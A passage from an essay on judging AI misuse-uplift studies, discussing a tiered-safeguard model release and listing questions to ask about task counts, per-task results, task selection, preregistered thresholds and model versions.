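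Developers can also make a restriction hinder less legitimate research, instead of arguing about the evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to everybody, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer. If vetting works, a smaller probability of danger is enough to justify the safeguards on Fable 5.2, because fewer researchers lose access. This arrangement does not help researchers whom the company rejects or who can't wait for approval.

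### What to ask about any uplift claim

A short summary of an uplift study is rarely enough for a decision. Readers should ask for these facts:

- How many tasks were there? Steps in one procedure or one simulated network should count as one task unless the researchers can show otherwise.
- What was the result on each task? A reader needs the number of people and successes in each arm, with an interval, including for tasks on which nobody succeeded. For a chain of steps, the report should also show where people stopped.
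- Who chose the tasks, and how? A developer that selects its own scenario may choose one that makes its model look safe, even without meaning to.
- What did the researchers register before they saw the results? This should include the main outcome, the weights of the tasks and the level of uplift that would lead to action. If the threshold appeared only afterwards, the developer may have set it just above the result.
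- Which models and tools did people use, and when? The answer should name the version and say whether its safeguards were on, whether it could act as an agent, how much practice people had, and what the control group could use.
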